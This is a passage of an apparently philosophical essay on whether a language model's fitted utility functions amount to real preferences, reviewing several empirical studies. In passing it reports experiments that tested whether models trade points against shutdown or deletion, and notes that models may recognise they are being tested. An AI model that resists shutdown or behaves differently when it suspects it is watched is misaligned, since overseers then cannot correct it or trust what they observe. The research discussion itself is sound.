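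Comparing the two kinds of question produced the clearest failures. Depending on the model, 42% to 88% of these comparisons showed a statistically significant discrepancy. In 2% to 12.5% of them, the model significantly favoured opposite offers under the two kinds of question. The researchers also compared direct questions about two offers with the sum of two intermediate steps. Results varied more between models here, with significant discrepancies in 6% to 69% of comparisons, and reversals were rare.

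Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant discrepancies of both kinds but the largest overall error for hotels. Its answers may have varied more from one call to the next, which would make real inconsistencies harder to detect. If so, counting failed tests would make the least precise model look the most consistent.

A defender of the utility function could give up the assumption that benefit equals value minus price. People with little money may care more about each dollar as prices rise. This might matter for an apartment that costs $2,400 a month, but it probably doesn't explain errors of $100 or more on hotel rooms costing about $550. More plausibly, the two questions measure different things. When a model is asked for a maximum price and no price is listed, it may rely on what such rooms usually cost. In that case, a researcher could keep a separate utility function for each kind of question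 but could no longer combine the answers.

Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. People's answers about willingness to pay also depend on how the question is asked, so the results don't show that the models are less consistent than the people they are supposed to represent.

### Tests with budgets

The older way to test for a utility function is to give the chooser a budget and check the purchases against GARP. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which Mazeika and colleagues cite, Yiting Chen and three co-authors had GPT divide budgets in decisions about risk, delayed payment, sharing and food. GPT's choices came closer to satisfying GARP than those of human subjects, but how close they came depended on how the prompt framed the decision.

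Such a test doesn't depend on the strong thesis, because unspent money reveals strict preferences. But it assumes that the model prefers more of each good to less and interprets the prices correctly. If rewording the prices lowers the score, a defender can say the model misinterpreted them, though it should then also make errors when the researcher asks it to calculate what each bundle costs.

Mazeika and colleagues object that these studies cover a narrow range of choices, such as a few budget allocations. This is a fair objection to calling a model rational in general, but the 500 outcomes in their own study have no prices.

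### Why the results differ

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because Mazeika and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues both tested Qwen 2.5 14B. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, it violates the strong condition on all four tasks, with a median excess of three to six percentage points. Both studies' findings can be true of the same model, since only Chawla and colleagues' finding depends on the sizes of the win rates.

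Consistency also depends on the range of options. Nearly any stable chooser will consistently prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, but 50 jokes or 50 long-lived isotopes offer many more close comparisons. Portfolios also offer close comparisons, but two numbers describe each one completely, and a simple formula can rank them. A model that applies such a formula will avoid cycles even if it has no stable ranking of jokes. Consistency on one set of options is therefore little reason to expect it on another.

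The studies also differ in what they count as failure. Mazeika and colleagues report how closely a utility function fits and how the fit changes with scale, but they set no threshold for rejecting the function. Chawla and colleagues and Ford and colleagues test for exact agreement, which enough repeated answers will reject even if the discrepancy is tiny, such as the 0.02-point excess for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. The errors for hotel rooms, at 19% or more, are large enough to change which room a person should book.

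Researchers could resolve part of the disagreement with the existing answers about the 500 outcomes, by keeping the two presentation orders separate and comparing the observed win rates with those that the fitted means and variances predict. If close pairs showed more majority cycles than sampling error can explain, the data would contradict the Thurstonian model. Otherwise, the violations that Chawla and colleagues found would count only against the assumption that every item is equally noisy.

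## From a good fit to a preference: what may be attributed to an AI system

Suppose the disputes about noise end well for the utility hypothesis, and a model's choices among 500 outcomes match one utility function as closely as anyone could ask. Many researchers would then say that the model prefers the kayak to the horse. Spelled out, their argument has two premises:

1. The system's choices fit a utility function.
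2. Any system whose choices fit a utility function has the preferences that the function describes.
3. Therefore, the system has those preferences.

Cycle counts, win rates and held-out accuracy are evidence about premise 1 only, because premise 2 is a claim about what preferences are. How much the argument relies on premise 2 depends on what we count as a fit.

### The argument on the weak and strong readings

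On the weak reading, premise 1 is true of every system, because a constant utility function fits any record of choices. But if a model has picked the kayak over the horse, a constant function and one that gives the kayak higher utility both fit, so premise 2 would make the model both indifferent and not indifferent between the two.

We could repair the inference from fit to preference by attributing only what all the fitting functions have in common. But the constant function always fits, so we could not attribute any strict preference. We could say only that the model ranks the kayak at least as high as the horse, which weak necessitation already implied about that pick. This conclusion is empty because it is compatible with anything the model does next.

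If the model always prefers more money to less, then its choice of A over B plus $1 shows that it strictly prefers A to B. But this assumption already attributes a preference to the model, so it can't help show that the model has any.

On the strong reading, a cycle makes premise 1 false, so a fit is a substantive result. The argument now depends entirely on premise 2, which would also attribute preferences to the program that always picks the alphabetically earlier text, since that program's choices fit a utility function too.

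Strong necessitation doesn't justify premise 2, because it makes the same assumption about a single choice. If picking the kayak over the horse necessitates a strict preference, one pick is enough to establish a preference, with no need to fit a utility function. A researcher can still treat picks as strict when testing for a fit, as long as they don't take the fit as proof that the system has preferences.

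### A thermostat, a lookup table and a miser

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on below 19 and off above 21. Its behaviour fits a utility function that falls as the room gets further from 20 degrees. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating will stay off even if the room freezes. This refutes that function, but not one defined over the temperature of the sensor. By premise 2, the thermostat has a preference about its sensor, though most people would say it doesn't want anything.

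Suppose a researcher records one person's choices between all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes in a table, and a program answers by looking up those choices. Any utility function that fits the person's choices fits the program's equally well. But if one of the outcomes is a kayak and the person develops a fear of water, all their choices about the kayak may change at once. To change the program's choices in the same way, someone would have to edit up to 499 entries, because nothing in the table represents how good the kayak is.

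A language model playing a character is a harder case. If the prompt tells it to play a miser, it takes the money every time, and its choices fit a utility function that rises with money, but they fit a different function if the prompt tells it to play a monk. An actor who plays a miser doesn't become one, but an actor also has preferences of their own outside the role. It's less clear what preferences a language model has apart from those of its characters, since the helpful assistant that users normally meet may be another character, made the default by training.

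### Preferences as patterns of choice

Some philosophers of economics would accept premise 2 even for the thermostat. Christopher Clarke defends the view that when economists attribute preferences, they are giving a shorthand description of choices. An economist who wants to know how a tax will affect sales needs to know what shoppers buy at different prices. A description of those choices is useful even if the economist knows nothing about the shoppers' thinking, including whether they deliberate or follow a habit.

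Kate Vredenburgh answers the objection that a summary of someone's choices can't explain them. She argues that an explanation can work by unifying many facts instead of identifying their cause. A single ranking of 500 outcomes would unify 124,750 pairwise choices in this way.

Johanna Thoma accepts part of the argument from belief. She concedes that economists need some facts about people's minds to describe the options as the chooser sees them. But she thinks they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern of choice.

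Beck's 2024 reply returns to Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado cream. Thoma can describe Sam's option as "what looks like avocado cream", which predicts her next meal better than "wasabi" does. But then we can no longer find the pattern just by watching what Sam eats, because we also need to know what she thought she was eating.

Beck's objection also matters for language models. If a model picks "You receive a kayak" because the words are pleasant, it may reject the same kayak when the description changes. I will call anyone who identifies preferences with patterns of choice a behaviourist. A behaviourist can reply that the model's answers to reworded questions are also choices and belong to the pattern. I think this reply succeeds, but it means a utility function fitted to choices from one list of texts covers only part of the pattern.

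### Preferences as states of the chooser

Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that help cause choices. Daniel Hausman describes a preference as a comparison of two options that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Franz Dietrich and Christian List compare mental states in economics with electrons in physics. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because their best theories need them, and economists can believe in preferences for the same reason. Economists can then also use evidence other than choices, such as what people say.

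On this view, premise 2 is false and a good fit is only evidence of a preference. The less likely the fit would be without a preference, the stronger the evidence. Animals rarely rank hundreds of things consistently by accident. A language model, however, learns from text by people who have preferences, so it might reproduce their rankings just by predicting what they would write. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence of a preference in a model than in an animal.

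Functionalists define a preference by its causes and effects. A preference for tea is whatever state makes someone order tea, walk further to get it, and stop ordering it when they learn that the café's tea is stale. The state could be in a brain or a computer. On this view, the lookup table seems to lack preferences because none of its entries does all those things. The thermostat has a state with one cause and one effect, far fewer than a preference has. The miser would have a preference if the same state also affected how it planned and how it responded to news about money.

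Interpretationists, following Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, say that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. This view excludes simple cases such as the alphabetical program, even though it doesn't require us to find a particular state inside the system. The rule "return the earlier text in the alphabet" explains the program's behaviour completely and predicts its answers about new texts, while a list of 500 fitted utilities is longer and can't predict those answers.

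### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

We can also ask the reverse question of whether incoherent choices show that a system has no preferences. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the architecture of language models guarantees that they are incoherent. Their software outputs either the most probable next word or a random draw.

He assumes that the words' probabilities are semantically coherent, that is, that they reflect what the sentences mean and agree across questions. Suppose a model's answers about three actions reflect the following probabilities.

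| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The rankings that place A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that place B above C and those that place C above A. If the software always outputs the most probable answer, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A. If it also pays a little for each swap, someone can use it as a money pump.

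Goldstein gives a similar argument about beliefs. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model gives some probability to each of three forecasts.

| Probability of the forecast | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most probable answers are 30% for A, 40% for B, and 30% for A or B. If the model trades bets that pay $100 at these odds, it will buy the bets on A and B for $30 and $40 and sell the bet on A or B for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens, because any payout it receives goes to the buyer of the bet on A or B. A sensible person would average the forecasts, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%, and the first two sum to the third.

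These examples show that a next-word predictor can be incoherent, but not that it must be. Choosing the most probable answer works like a majority vote among the rankings. Majority votes can form a cycle, but not if one ranking has more than half the votes. Even wide uncertainty doesn't guarantee a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C gives some probability to all six rankings, and only 49% to the most likely one. Yet the most probable answer in every pair is the option with the higher score, so the model's choices never form a cycle. This agrees with the experiments on financial portfolios, where cycles were rare.

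If the software draws answers at random instead, Goldstein thinks that uncertainty between any two rankings is enough for a money pump. For example, a model that is uncertain between the rankings ABC and BAC always ranks C last, so its choices can't form a cycle of three. But it can pick A over B in one conversation and B over A in the next, and an adversary could charge it for both swaps. On the strong reading, such a reversal refutes every utility function unless we allow for noise.

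The argument also depends on asking each question in a separate conversation. Goldstein accepts that a model could keep its answers consistent if it can see its earlier ones. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have the same preferences in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one. If only agents of the context have preferences, utilities fitted to answers from thousands of separate conversations don't describe any agent's preferences.

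### People are incoherent too

People sometimes choose in cycles, but we still attribute desires to them. Goldstein agrees and rejects the extreme view that only perfectly coherent choosers have beliefs and desires. He thinks people and language models differ in what best explains their choices. People mostly pursue what they want, though noise or particular biases sometimes interfere. He thinks language models' choices are better explained by their token probabilities.

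This contrast seems too sharp to me. Token probabilities explain a model's answers in roughly the way that nerve signals explain a person's, and in both cases we can still ask why the model or person favours one option. If a model's probabilities follow a fixed ranking except for some randomness, the ranking explains why the model picks the kayak over the horse and lets us predict its other choices. Goldstein himself allows that an organism that maximises expected utility 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random can have beliefs and desires. A language model whose sampling errors were equally rare would behave in much the same way.

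His example of a cycle also has the same structure as the choices of Jim's adviser, whose majorities formed a cycle although she followed a strict ranking every day. If we accept that her preferences were transitive, we need another reason to treat a language model differently. One possible reason is that we know what changed her ranking, whereas the rankings in a model's probabilities may not correspond to anything it consistently acts on.

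Goldstein's argument about functional roles doesn't depend on how often cycles occur. Human beliefs combine with desires to determine how attractive each action is, but a model's output depends on which words are probable, and probabilities combine differently from values. If A and B can't both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, while the expected value of "A or B" lies between their values.

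He admits that this isn't conclusive, because earlier parts of the network could calculate beliefs and utilities and use them to set the token probabilities. I think this concession is important, because Buchanan and Foster trained a model whose scores for "A" and "B" closely followed a utility formula. The final step of predicting a word therefore doesn't prevent utilities from guiding the answer. No one has yet shown that anything similar happens in models without such training.

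Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested models for coherence by offering them trade-offs. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but choosing 3 would also bring a penalty such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power. A separate version rewarded choosing 2 with free time. They varied the intensity of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times. Of 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward, 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Five were meaningfully coherent according to the abstract, but the introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four.

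A model that always chooses 3 shows no trade-off, but a utility function that depends only on points fits its choices perfectly. The prompts also told the models that their goal was to maximise points, so the model might just have been following instructions. These results may count against the idea that the models care about shutdown, but a missing trade-off isn't a cycle and doesn't refute a utility function.

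### Offering a model what it chose

Functionalists expect a preference to affect more than answers to questions about it. Zhou and Ackerman tested for such an effect with a writing competition in which a sponsor promised to fund an outcome if the model's text won. The fitted utilities predicted choices well, but the model didn't reliably write better when a preferred outcome was at stake.

The outcomes were policies or numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. For each model, the researchers paired an outcome from the top third of its ranking with one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged the texts in 8,400 such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the preferred outcome's average win rate was 48.7% to 53.6%, so a large average effect on these tasks is unlikely. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed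 a statistically reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

Several controls make the result more convincing.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first text |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The judges could therefore detect differences in quality, and the models had room to improve. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality either. The results were similar when the models reasoned before writing their essays.

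But a failure to try harder doesn't rule out a preference. Suppose extra effort lowers the model's utility by c and raises its estimated chance of winning by d, and the promised outcome is worth U more than nothing. The effort is worthwhile only if dU is greater than c. If the model assumes that its effort will hardly affect the result, d is close to zero, and even a very valuable outcome shouldn't change its writing. To refute the preference, we would also need to know what the model believes about the competition.

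The model may also not believe the sponsor is real. Zhou and Ackerman's result for harmful outcomes partly answers this objection, because promises of harm appeared in a similar competition and did affect the writing. But a model might write worse after reading about a harmful project because training has made it cautious about such words, even if it thinks the project is fictional. A better test would use a consequence the model can check, such as access to a tool it has repeatedly chosen.

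A conscientious surgeon may like one patient more than another but operate equally well on both. Similarly, if a model has learned in training to write to a certain standard whatever is at stake, it could have preferences that never affect its writing. This would explain why urging it to try harder works, since that changes the standard the user is asking for. But a preference that affected only answers to direct questions would play very little of a preference's usual role, and a functionalist would have good reason to doubt that it was a preference.

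### Making models do the work they choose

*Utility Engineering* had the model choose between outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, but did not carry them out. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choice matter more directly by having 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. The paper reports three experiments.

In the first, each model chose between two versions of the same task, one always twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. At equal output length, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models, although the trend was not statistically significant among the nine that answered without reasoning first.

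In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote 20 "leisure" questions to elicit the kind of text models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model chose the leisure questions most often. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear.

The third experiment used professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Models chose professional, scientific and technical work most often and real estate least often. The software cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but the models weren't told about this limit before they chose.

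These choices had consequences, but it is less clear that the consequences mattered to the models. Economists let people keep what they choose because they already know that people care about money or time. Wang and colleagues use task choices to find out what models care about, so they can't assume that a model minds doing a tedious task. Having the model perform the task does show that the answer "A" leads to the corresponding behaviour, which a hypothetical question can't show.

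The results have other possible explanations. A model rewarded in training for correct answers might avoid a list of 160 temperature conversions because it offers many chances to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor has no wrong answer. Models may also choose leisure questions because these questions resemble text the models already tend to write. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could explain the choices. To separate tedium from the risk of error, a researcher could offer long tasks that are dull but hard to get wrong, such as copying one word many times.

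Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models chose in cycles less often on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models that most strongly favoured one position. For the professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers prefer the results for all the models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is right if we are testing whether the choices fit a utility function over tasks. But a mentalist would want to exclude the effect of a habit of choosing the first option, since it is not evidence of how the model evaluates the tasks.

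Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues reply that the models have to do the work anyway, and that it isn't obvious which task a tester would want them to choose. The second point is stronger, since a model has no obvious reason to fake a dislike of real estate. But a model that recognised a test of its personality might choose the thoughtful question because that is what an interesting AI character would do. Comparing these choices with choices in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test, would help to settle this.

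Goldstein also co-wrote this paper, which need not conflict with his earlier argument about incoherence. The paper uses "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, so a model can have preferences in this sense even if it lacks the beliefs and desires he discusses in the earlier work.

### Comparing what models say with what they do

If several independent measures agree, the simplest explanation is often that they measure the same thing. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, applied this idea to three Claude models. They asked each model what it would like to talk about, then let it explore a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

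Each model explored the building in ten sessions without charges or payments. In ten more sessions, after the first four letters, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room with criticism cost 2. In another ten, the model instead earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. A model that read equally from all four rooms would take 25% of its letters from each.

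| Model | Share from the favourite room, no coins | With entry fees | With payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 chose to read what they said they liked, while 3.7 Sonnet's choices hardly matched its stated preferences. The results with coins are difficult to interpret because the researchers never told the models what coins were for. A model that valued coins could reasonably spend its time in the room that paid most, and 3.7 Sonnet collected 1,150 coins on average. The fees also did little to constrain Opus 4, which still had at least 128 of its 200 coins at the end of every session with a recorded balance.

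The agreement between words and behaviour is also weaker evidence than it would be in an animal, because both measures come from the same text-producing system. If training has made a model likely to write about consciousness, it may both name consciousness as its favourite topic and choose letters about it. A behaviourist would count both as part of one pattern, but a mentalist would ask whether the topic attracts the model or is only likely to appear in its output.

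In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot tests, Opus 4 often wrote that the building might be a test of its reasoning or ethics. It no longer did so in the actual sessions, and they think this was due to a change in the tone of the critical letters. This makes it less likely that suspicion explains the results, but a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

In a second experiment, they gave four models a 42-item questionnaire about psychological well-being, with total scores from 42 to 294. Each model's answers were fairly consistent under any one set of instructions, but irrelevant changes to the prompt shifted the totals. Opus 4 averaged 178 normally and 204 when it had to put its answers in a block of computer code. For 3.7 Sonnet, the average rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate a fictional conversation for publication. If the scores measured a stable level of well-being,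 these changes shouldn't affect them. The results are strong evidence against using the questionnaire as such a measure, but not against the models having preferences, since a person can have preferences and still report their well-being badly.

### What would count against a preference?

Suppose a model usually picks the kayak over the horse, and someone claims that it prefers the kayak. What would refute this claim depends on their view of preferences.

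| What a preference is | What a good fit establishes | Evidence against a preference for the kayak |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of choice | A preference within the range of choices tested | The model picks the horse when the wording, order or setting changes |
| A state of mind behind the choice | Some support for such a state | Something other than an evaluation of the two outcomes, such as a pleasant word, causes the picks |
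| A functional role | One part of the role | The picks have no effect on plans, effort or responses to new information, although the model could act on them |
| Part of the best interpretation | A preference, if no rival explains more | A simpler explanation predicts the same picks and others besides |

The same experiment can therefore refute one claim without refuting another. Zhou and Ackerman's results give a functionalist a reason to doubt the preference. They don't count against a behaviourist who claimed only that the model picks certain texts, because the utilities still predicted those picks. But if the behaviourist had claimed that the model favours the outcome in general, that claim would also cover the essays, which don't fit it.

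On any of these views, data can refute the claim that a model has a preference if whoever makes the claim says in advance what else the preference should affect. Deciding after each failed prediction that the model didn't believe the prompt, or that the preference exists only in answers to direct questions, is the same kind of excuse as redescribing the options after finding a cycle in the choices.

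### Values and welfare

For safety, what a model will do often matters more than whether it has a mind. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern, because these preferences didn't motivate the models. This is reassuring if the worry is that a model might secretly work harder for one nationality than another, but less so if a hospital asks the model to decide which patients to treat first. In that case the choice itself is the harmful act, and no further motivation is needed. A pattern of choice is therefore enough to cause concern if it also appears in such decisions, which can be tested directly.

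Claims that a model values something usually cover more than one kind of choice. People who say that a model values Japanese lives more than American ones normally expect this to affect its advice, its plans and what it does with tools. A utility function fitted to answers about lives doesn't establish any of this. Zhou and Ackerman also left the most advanced models out of their study because of the cost, so neither the fit nor the missing incentive is much evidence of what stronger models would do.

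Attributing welfare to a system requires a further step. On some theories, someone is better off when they get what they prefer. If any pattern of choice counted as a preference, these theories would imply that we harm the alphabetical program by giving it texts in the wrong order. Anyone who finds this absurd must either define preference more strictly or require something else, such as consciousness, before a preference matters morally. Tagliabue and Dung ask how to measure a model's welfare on the explicit assumption that it has any, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

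Evidence against preferences also has limited consequences for welfare. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that if the utilities don't motivate a model, the pleasant or unpleasant experiences that accompany such motivation in people may be absent too. This is reasonable for the outcomes the utilities cover, but other things could still matter to the model. For example, a person who wouldn't write a better essay to save a distant stranger can still suffer from a toothache.
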